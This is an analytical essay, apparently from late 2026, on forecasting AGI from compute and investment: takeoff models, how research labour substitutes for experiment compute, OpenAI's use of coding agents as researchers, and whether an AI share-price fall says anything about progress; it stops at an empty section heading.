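Someone forecasting what AI will do in the world has good reasons to care about the score and not its cost. Costs tend to fall, and in 2024 ARC Prize itself predicted that o3's abilities would compete with human work on price fairly soon. Within a year or so, the cost of $4,560 a puzzle was a badly outdated reason to dismiss the 87.5% score.

Some results are also worth almost any price because they need to be found only once. A company that finds a proof, or a dangerous flaw in widely used software, can copy the result for almost nothing. For this kind of work, the most expensive run is the best warning of what is possible. Price matters more for ordinary jobs, since no employer will pay thousands of dollars for a task that a person does for $5.

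Several definitions of AGI score ability alone. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, grades a system on ten equally weighted abilities, including speed but not cost. As EconoTimes pointed out in an October 2026 article about Astra's results, OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Price may matter indirectly under that definition, because a system that costs more than the workers it replaces would have little economic effect. On an ability-only definition, Heavy is closer to AGI than Light.

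ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition of AGI because that definition measures skill, which developers can buy. It defines AGI as learning as efficiently as people do. According to R&D World, ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 proof of AGI, because the games are limited and predictable. Astra may therefore fall short of the definition even though it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

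The cost of achieving o3's score fell from $4,560 to $12 in about a year, mainly because newer models needed far fewer attempts. If it had fallen only as fast as the cost of computation, assuming that halves every two years, the same drop would have taken about 17 years. Forecasters who ignore the cost because they expect it to fall are therefore still relying on research to reduce it.

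## AI agents as researchers: compute inside forecasting models

To predict when AGI will arrive from trends in compute, forecasters have to decide how the chips will be used. In the most detailed forecasting models, compute is used to train new models, run experiments, and run AI systems that do research themselves. The third use was largely hypothetical when the first of these forecasting models appeared in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 it was part of daily work at OpenAI. This use makes it harder to classify chips as either research or an input to it, because the AI systems running on them do the thinking and coding that used to distinguish research from its inputs.

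### Where infrastructure spending enters the models

Tom Davidson built the oldest of the three models compared here while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) assumes that AI becomes steadily more capable as training compute grows. The model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run Davidson's model with their own assumptions.

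Infrastructure spending enters Davidson's model as the stock of chips, which can be used for training, experiments, and automated research. More training compute directly makes AI more capable. More compute for experiments and automated research improves software, which makes each training run more effective. Better AI can then do more of the research tasks, and the cycle repeats. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected it to take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

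The model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and methods then improved faster than he had assumed, and the same model with newer data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the inputs moved the forecast by about a decade without any change to the theory of how compute leads to progress.

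*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, has separate variables for investment in hardware, research on better hardware and research on better software. It counts data centre spending as investment in hardware. At the prices the paper uses, a dollar buys about 10^18 operations a year, so $100 billion of chips would supply about 10^29. The real figure would be lower because the estimate leaves out buildings and power. The model also assumes that costs rise more than quadratically with the pace of expansion, so a company or country that doubles its spending to expand faster can get much less than twice the new capacity.

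Effective compute in GATE then changes each year as follows:

```
change = gain from better software
         − loss from worn-out or outdated chips
         + effective compute of newly bought chips
```

Suppose the world has 100 units of effective compute, software efficiency grows by 100% a year, and new chips add 50 units a year. About 30% of hardware is lost each year, according to the paper. Effective compute then grows by 100 − 30 + 50 = 120 units a year. If everyone stopped buying chips, it would still grow by 70 units, because better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware designs help only with new purchases.

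The new chips either train models or run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and inference determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. In the paper's example, letting a model use 100 times as much inference compute on a hard task has the same effect as training it with 10 times as much compute.

In *GATE*, research progress depends on how much money society spends on research, regardless of who or what does the work. Buying chips therefore speeds up research only indirectly, by automating jobs and making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. This is close to the input-only view, although the research budget presumably covers some computing for experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE as dividing AI research into tasks, as Davidson did, but money is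 the only research input in GATE's equations for software and hardware progress. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo released in December 2025, follows a single leading developer. It starts from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, and predicts when AI will replace the developer's programmers and then its researchers. The forecasters enter a projection of the developer's future compute, which is used for training, experiments and running automated programmers. The model has no variable for infrastructure spending.

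In most of the simulations, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software. Infrastructure still matters because software research needs experiments. Once AI writes all the code, further improvements in coding matter less and less, since the developer doesn't have enough compute to test everything the AI can produce. Better "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, still helps. In the fastest scenarios, taste improves so quickly that each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. In other scenarios, progress stalls until the developer gets more compute.

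| Model | Where infrastructure spending enters | What more of it changes | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, 2023 | Stock of compute | Training, experiments and automated research | AGI in 2040, with the original settings |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Investment in hardware | Which tasks AI can do, and how many digital workers do them | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Assumed path of one developer's compute | Training, experiments and automated coding | Fully automated coding in 2032 |

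The AI Futures Project has revised the AI Futures Model twice in 2026. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The summer revision changed how the model treats compute. A developer now has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. AI researchers might invent a much better training method in a week, but the developer would still need enough chips and time to use it.

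The summer revision also included a simpler forecast that left out compute. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The more elaborate versions gave similar dates. But this method can't show whether more data centres would bring the date forward, because it assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue.

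### Can more researchers replace chips?

The models need a rule for combining experiment compute with research labour. Economists often use this one, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

```
Y = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)
```

Y is research output, C is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1, the highest value allowed, they are fully interchangeable, so a developer could replace any number of chips by hiring. As r becomes very negative, output depends only on the scarcer input, so extra researchers with no chips to test their ideas add nothing. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0 it becomes C^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. Tadepalli's estimate of how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic used this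 form.

Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight (a = 0.5), and that the developer then gets ten times as much labour but no more chips. For r = −1,

```
Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10)^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8
```

Other values of r give very different results:

| r | Output with 10× labour | With 100× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |
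| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If r is below zero, adding labour without more compute can raise output only up to a ceiling, though that ceiling can be high. In this example, the AI Futures Model's median setting of about −0.155 would give 2.9 times the output for ten times the labour, and a ceiling of almost 90 times. "Compute is a bottleneck" could therefore mean that AI researchers can at most double the pace of research, or that they can multiply it many times.

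The weight a matters too. With r = −1, ten times the labour multiplies output by 3.6 if compute has a weight of 0.2, but only by 1.2 if it has a weight of 0.8. In the Cobb-Douglas case, an efficient company would spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, so its spending shows the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour in technological research as a whole an exponent of 0.7, since US data suggest that labour accounts for around 70% of R&D spending. Ten times the labour would then multiply output by five. AI developers spend a much smaller share on labour. MiniMax's staff cost at most a quarter of what it spent on staff and research compute together, and with an exponent of 0.25, ten times the labour would multiply output by only 1.8.

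Some forecasts avoid the problem by assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and combines labour and compute in the Cobb-Douglas form, which rules out a ceiling. The model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* goes further by treating compute purely as a source of AI labour, leaving out shortages of training and experiment compute. The paper states this restriction, and its results are not evidence that such shortages won't matter.

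### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI developers can replace compute with labour. They wanted to know whether AI could improve itself explosively through better software alone. If it could, existing data centres might be enough, and building more would matter much less than forecasters who focus on infrastructure suppose.

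Their model of progress in methods is

```
yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(C, L)^λ
L = human researchers + A × inference compute / c
```

A is the quality of the methods, F is the production function above, θ is a constant, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better methods. The exponent φ reflects whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working at the same time reduce each other's productivity more.

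Economists describe substitution with the elasticity σ, which equals 1/(1 − r). A value above 1 means that labour can replace compute fairly easily, and a value below 1 means that each needs the other. In the model, an explosion requires:

| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

With made-up values of φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the sum in the top row is 1.2, which is above 1, so progress explodes. The sum in the middle row is only 0.8, and φ alone is below 1 in the bottom row, so progress doesn't explode in either case. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because it would make methods improve explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers.

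To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year (although the periods they list add up to 25). The idea was to see how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff:

```
log(research compute per employee)
  = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)
```

If the relative price of labour rises by 1% and companies increase compute per employee by 2%, σ is 2. Compute then takes a growing share of the budget because companies replace labour with it so readily.

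This first version gave σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With equal weights in the production function, ten times the labour would multiply output by 4.6.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A company that doubles both its research compute and its largest training run can afford only the same number of them. The price of computing fell, but models grew so much that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying it, which suggests they had no good alternative. When Whitfill and Wu controlled for training compute in this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

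They also checked whether the results changed with different data and methods:

| Version | σ using compute | σ using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Changing the compute price lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold that determines whether compute is a bottleneck, although Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as similar to their main results. There is also good reason to expect a lower value. Better methods get more out of every operation, so the effective price of computing has fallen faster than the rent on chips. If the price fell further than the data show, companies responded less strongly to each percentage point of decline than the main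 estimate suggests.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments stays the same unless developers get better at learning from small ones. If σ were close to zero, extra researchers would be useless without more of these experiments, and the companies would have had no reason to hire them. But all four companies grew, OpenAI from a small non-profit into a large company, so either the ratio changed, developers learned to do more with smaller experiments, or σ isn't close to zero.

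The ratio also looks wrong. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on R&D compute for other work as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio was similar in 2016, when OpenAI's models were tiny.

Both versions share the remaining weaknesses. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimated from job postings and similar sources. An AI boom could also raise both researchers' pay and companies' demand for chips, which would look like substitution even if neither input could replace the other. The check with local wages is meant to deal with this.

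The second version is based on a more realistic idea than the first, since some methods work in small models and fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were right, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the result. But the data for the second version are too poor to establish that σ is zero. The paper is therefore weak evidence about the answer, though it is good evidence that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

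Even if σ is below 1, compute may be less of a limit than these conditions imply. They rest on the assumption that better methods reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. If a new method halves both, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so neither limits the other. This could help a developer that kept its models at the same level of capability for a while and tested ideas with less compute, but not one that used every efficiency gain to train a larger model, because its full-size experiments would grow as well.

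### OpenAI's coding agents

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, though they considered 2024 borderline. That assumption is now badly out of date. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding-agent inference a day, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth.

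The spending has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This can't last long, because another twelve doublings would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million. The growth has also been uneven. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which daily spending levelled off at around $150 to $165 in early summer, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that it climbed because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

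These dollar figures are a poor measure of how much research the agents do. They are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which may be well above its own costs. If Willison is right about the new model, spending may have risen partly because the agents were using a more expensive model. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

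The agents' running time is a better measure. Until June it totalled less than the human staff's working time, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, research labour would have grown 4.1-fold. In the production function with equal weights and no additional experiment compute, that would multiply output by 1.6 if r is −1 and by 2.3 if r is 0.5.

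The assumption that the hours are equal is probably wrong. Agents can write code much faster than people, but they need supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, and warns that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

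The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. This fits the idea that agents make researchers more productive, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot, which could explain part of the increase. The record therefore doesn't show that agents can replace chips, and it may mean that agents use up available compute faster.

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons in August, it also inadvertently tested how easily research compute moves between jobs. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, so treating a developer's compute as one pool is a reasonable simplification for forecasters, at least for work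 of this kind.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The team of about 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI is a purer example of compute doing research. The agents worked for 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour working days. OpenAI hasn't said what this cost. At an assumed $10 per agent-hour, the work would have cost about $8.8 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spends on R&D compute in a year.

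Nearly all of this compute counts as labour (L) in the production function. A mathematician needs time to think and a way to check the argument, and a computer can check a finished proof with far less compute than agents need to find it. Labour can therefore produce results in mathematics with very little experiment compute. But in AI research, someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. The proof shows that agents can supply a lot of useful research labour, but it doesn't show that more labour would speed up AI research by the same amount.

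The agents' combined running time also overstates how much faster they were than a smaller team. A standard assumption in growth models is that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that such models leave out limits on dividing work among many researchers and combining the results, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even with the standard formula and an exponent of one half, 10,000 agents would work only 100 times as fast as one, so the 88 hours would equal about a year of work by a single agent, rather than a century. If Trammell is right, at some point adding agents would help even less than this.

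People may have contributed more to the proof than one would infer from the number of agents. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Labour, equipment or both?

Some observers treat the agents as equipment. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, compares their inference to "heavy tooling capex" in a factory that runs several shifts. The comparison fits the chips, which are long-lived assets that can run all night, better than it fits the inference. Paying for inference is more like paying wages than buying a machine, because nobody can keep an hour of inference and use it again next year.

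An economist would ask what the agents replace. When OpenAI's researchers ask an agent for help with failed experiments instead of asking colleagues, the agent is doing labour. When the same chips train a small model to test an idea, they are doing what laboratory equipment does. The chip is equipment in both cases, but the work it performs can be labour. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to a single chip-hour, but harder when an agent is itself the subject of the experiment. For example, researchers might run 1,000 copies of an agent on programming tasks to compare two ways of training it. That inference is experiment compute, because the copies write code only so that researchers can measure how well they do it.

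Infrastructure matters more if agents do most of the labour. With a fixed human staff and equal weights, doubling a developer's experiment compute raises research output by 33% if r is −1 and by 46% if r is 0.5. But if agents do all the research, doubling the chips doubles both the experiments and the researchers who design them. Research output then doubles whatever the value of r, although progress in methods could grow by less because of diminishing returns. The disagreement over whether labour can replace compute would still matter for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, but much less for one that keeps buying more.

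The use of AI agents as researchers strengthens the case for using a developer's compute to predict its future research. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which leads to better AI. Automated research would tighten that loop, but only if the compute goes to research, and a developer with popular products has a strong incentive to use it for customers instead.

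The input-only view has to change the most, because its supporters count writing experiments as research, and agents now write many of them. Supporters could count the agents' inference as research and continue to exclude the chip-hours that run the experiments. The inference of the Navier–Stokes agents would then count, and so would part of OpenAI's electricity bill. This makes more sense than insisting that only people do research, a position the Frascati Manual comes close to by requiring a researcher for every R&D project. Under that rule, a company that automated its laboratory would appear to do less and less research while discovering more and more.

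The use-based view needs only better records to cover agents. Published figures often class all inference as serving customers, which would leave out the agents' research. A company should also record an agent's work on a product feature separately from its work on an experiment, as it would for a human programmer. Forecasters have to avoid counting the chips twice by adding their cost to the market value of the agents' work. If a researcher uses $600 of inference a day, for example, the $600 already includes the cost of the chips.

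Adding computing power to run more AI agents isn't itself research, just as hiring researchers isn't, because the research begins only when they start work. This weakens a new argument for treating scaling as research, which is that a larger data centre can now hold a larger research staff. The argument works better for the first attempts to run very large teams of agents. Nobody knew in advance how well 10,000 agents could divide up a famous mathematical problem, and OpenAI presumably learned something about that as well as about fluid flow.

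## Funding as evidence about AGI: the dispute over an AI bubble

In October 2025 a sceptic of near-term AGI asked people who expected it soon whether they would change their minds if the AI bubble burst. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* defines a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed what the underlying business justifies. The sceptic suspected a bubble because investors were counting on AI to raise productivity and there was little sign that it had. Progress from scaling also seemed to be slowing. Each tenfold increase in compute brought less practical benefit than the last and was harder to pay for, and training data was limited.

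One reply pointed out that funding is both an input to AGI, because developers need money to train models, and an indicator of it, because investors who spend heavily presumably expect a return. A crash could therefore delay AGI or suggest that it had been further away all along.

### Where the money goes

The sceptic thought most of the capital was going to data centres and to research that could quickly become a product. The sceptic estimated that about 99% was spent on turning language models into products, and doubted that basic research was any easier to fund than three years earlier. The other side replied that anyone with a good idea for building AGI could now find money in or around the big AI companies. These companies also do many kinds of research. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes work on AI theory, safety and other sciences as well as on its commercial models. Epoch AI's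 breakdown of OpenAI's compute also came up, but it couldn't settle the dispute because experiments need not be basic research.

The 99% figure is a guess, and a share is the wrong measure of how well funded basic research is. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor David Cahn (2026) reports that most forecasts put the large cloud companies' data centre spending in 2026 at around $750 billion. One per cent of that is $7.5 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire R&D expense in 2024. Basic research could therefore receive a tiny share of the money and still be better funded than ever. Nobody in the discussion could say whether it is. The sceptic thought DeepMind's basic research might even have shrunk since Google merged its AI labs and turned towards products.

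The sceptic also relied on remarks by three well-known researchers. Only Chollet's has a clear origin, a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet said that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and called them an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He recalled that around 2015 perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He was complaining about a lack of variety, which more money wouldn't necessarily fix. Chollet was launching the ARC Prize at the time, which gave him a reason to want attention for other approaches. Since then, systems built on language models have nearly reached the maximum score on the first two versions of his own test. These results weaken his claim but don't quite refute it, because the systems also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

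Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, returned to the company in early 2023 and left a year later. The sceptic believed that Karpathy had wanted to do fundamental research while OpenAI wanted him to work on products, but gave no quotation to support this. In his public post about leaving, Karpathy wrote that nothing in particular had happened and that he planned to work on personal projects. People are often tactful when they leave a job, so the sceptic's account could still be true. The remark attributed to Sutton, that it is hard to get money for basic research, is a paraphrase from memory of an unnamed interview, so it isn't clear whether he meant companies, universities or governments.

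### What a crash would reveal

A crash is weak evidence about AGI if it has some other cause. People in the same discussion suggested such causes as export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan, slightly disappointing sales, and one struggling company giving up on language models. They also argued that anyone who would predict a later date for AGI after a crash should have predicted an earlier one during the boom.

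*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical late-2025 essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, rejects that symmetry with an analogy to chess. If computers couldn't play chess, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but they have played it well since the 1990s and AGI did not follow. Similarly, the essay argues, AI that can't make money from office work is probably not close to AGI, but it could make money and still not be close.

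The evidence can be lopsided like this, but only within limits. Suppose someone thinks AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance, and that a crash has a 40% chance if AGI is that close and a 70% chance if it isn't.

```
chance of a crash     = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 64%
AGI by 2030, crash    = 0.08 / 0.64           ≈ 13%
AGI by 2030, no crash = 0.12 / 0.36           ≈ 33%
```

A crash lowers their estimate by about 7 points, and the absence of one raises it by 13. The more confidently they expect a crash, the less it changes their estimate, because they have already taken most of it into account. This is awkward for the essay, which calls a bubble highly probable but also says its bursting would be a strong signal.

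The author also read every analyst report they could find and saw no sign that investors were pricing in AGI. The reports predicted better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer support. If investors were not pricing in AGI, a crash would mainly show that they had been too hopeful about ordinary software.

### Cahn's argument that only AGI could justify the spending

Cahn takes nearly the opposite view of what investors are betting on. He is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has backed OpenAI and Sutskever's SSI, so he has money at stake in how investors see the industry. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then being proposed, with talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new capacity. He imagined one probability of AGI implied by data centre spending and another implied by scientists'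 reasoning. He thought the two were moving apart because spending was rising while leading researchers were predicting later dates for AGI than they had before.

Nobody can calculate the probability of AGI from investment in computing power and energy, because the same spending could reflect a small chance of AGI or a large chance of profitable products. Companies may also invest because their rivals are investing.

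Whether Cahn's claim holds depends on the size of the plans. His July 2026 update assumes that AI revenue must eventually be twice the cost of the data centres so that the cloud provider and the AI company can earn a 50% margin. The $750 billion of spending in 2026 would therefore require $1.5 trillion of revenue over the equipment's lifetime. If data centres cost $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, 250 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion and require $15 trillion of revenue, or $3 trillion a year for five years.

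For comparison, a reader of Cahn's essay roughly estimated what AI agents well short of AGI could be worth. The world pays about $55 trillion a year in wages and produces about $110 trillion of output. If these agents cut wage costs by 1% and raised output by 3%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year. AI companies would have to collect more than three-quarters of that to pay for 250 gigawatts, which is hard to believe. For 100 gigawatts, they would need less than a third. Cahn is therefore probably right about the most extreme plans, but "nothing short of AGI" is too strong for the smaller ones. In his update, he is also more hopeful about revenue, because AI coding has given data centres a clearer way to pay for themselves.

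Cahn also argued that the rush to scale language models might make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. High salaries draw people out of PhD programmes and into companies, where they must show results within one to three years and fashionable ideas prevail. If he is right, infrastructure spending can hold back research as well as support it. His argument assumes that AGI needs new science, as Sutskever also holds. The events of 2026 cannot test a claim about so long a period.

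### What a 50% cut in infrastructure spending would do

If the companies decided in December 2026 to halve their infrastructure spending, their models would hardly be affected at first. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, notes that past investment has "baked in" a lot of growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect.

The eventual delay depends greatly on whether the companies halve their planned purchases or cut purchases to half their earlier level. In a made-up example, they start 2027 with 100 units of compute, lose 30% of their stock each year and plan to double it every year. The 2027 deliveries are already on order and arrive as planned. From 2028, they buy each year either half of what they had planned for that year or half of what they bought in 2027. Research gets a constant share of the stock, and its pace rises with the square root of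 compute, as in Gan's scenario. The example leaves out the help that better AI gives to research.

| Purchases from 2028 | Stock, end of 2028 | Stock, end of 2029 | Delay if AGI was due at end of 2029 | Delay if AGI was due at end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 400 | 800 | None | None |
| Half of each year's plan | 270 | 449 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Half of 2027's purchases, no growth | 205 | 209 | 16 months | Over 10 years |

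If spending doubles every year, a one-time 50% cut delays it by at most a year as long as growth then resumes, but if growth stops, spending falls further behind its earlier trend every year. A reported 50% cut could describe either case, so a forecaster should find out which before changing any forecast dates.

On the input-only view, the cut removes no research by itself. Researchers keep their jobs and ideas, and AGI is delayed only if a chip shortage stops them from testing those ideas, which would happen in 2028 at the earliest. The length of the delay would depend on how well research labour can replace experiments. A supporter of this view who thinks AGI requires a new idea should barely change their predicted date, and one who accepts Cahn's argument about talent might even expect AGI sooner.

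On the use-based view, the effect depends on whether companies cut chip-hours for research or for customers. Suppose they had planned to use half of the 400 units for each, but have only 270 at the end of 2028. If they protect research, it still gets 200 units and there is no delay. If they protect customers, research gets 70 units, 35% of the plan, and runs at about 59% of its planned pace. A company that needs revenue to pay its debts would probably protect its customers. On this view, a delay from 2028 onwards is therefore likely, but estimating its length requires evidence about workloads.

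People who count scaling as research should change their forecast dates for AGI the most, and should do so as soon as a company cancels a cluster, because they consider the cancelled training run an experiment. The model's absence would only become noticeable in 2028 or 2029. If companies halve each year's plan, a cluster of a given size arrives up to a year late, but if growth ends, it may never arrive. Even then, a company can train a larger model on the same chips by running fewer small experiments, so on this view the size of the largest run matters more than the total budget.

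### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell repeatedly that autumn. On 30 October the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, dropped more than 3.5% as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). A bigger fall came on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres and gave the Democrats control of Congress. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared construction delays, and that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller data centre companies to borrow. Two of these companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month.

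Another fall, on 4 December, had different causes. Nvidia was late with its quarterly accounts, and OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, added that OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months, at an annual rate of $50 billion, largely because GPT-6.2 had met a lukewarm reception. On the same day, Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record high.

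Of these causes, only the reception of GPT-6.2 has much to do with how good the models are, and it concerns one company. Shares had also slipped in September after AI executives called for a slowdown in development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026), so investors can sell AI shares because progress seems too fast.

Meanwhile the models kept improving. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same pace and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending, but it had not slowed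 by November.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

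It is less certain how far the trend applies to ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, though newer models came closer than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with those that companies measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of any job, but they don't mean that progress has stopped.

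The share prices and the time horizons show that AI shares can fall sharply while AI improves quickly, which counts against using share prices to measure current progress. They don't show that AI could keep improving without the investment. The models that METR tested in November presumably ran on chips that companies had ordered well before the autumn, so METR would have found the same horizons even if every company had stopped building on 5 November.

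The companies had also kept building. Todd observed that shares can crash without investment falling much, since the largest cloud companies have steady income from other businesses, although he thought this less likely now that debt pays for more of the construction. The Nasdaq's fall of about 12% from its October record was mild for a burst bubble. The autumn was therefore a weak test of the sceptic's prediction.

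The effects of a real cut would appear later. The bank UBS estimates, according to Reuters, that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. If the companies in the example above lost 30% of their 2028 deliveries, they would end that year with 322 units of compute instead of 400, and research would be about 10% slower. Such a small change would be hard to detect because measurements of research speed are imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, with a range of about 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI's help with research keeps growing, it could also hide the effect of a cut for some time.

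### Premature credit and premature dismissal

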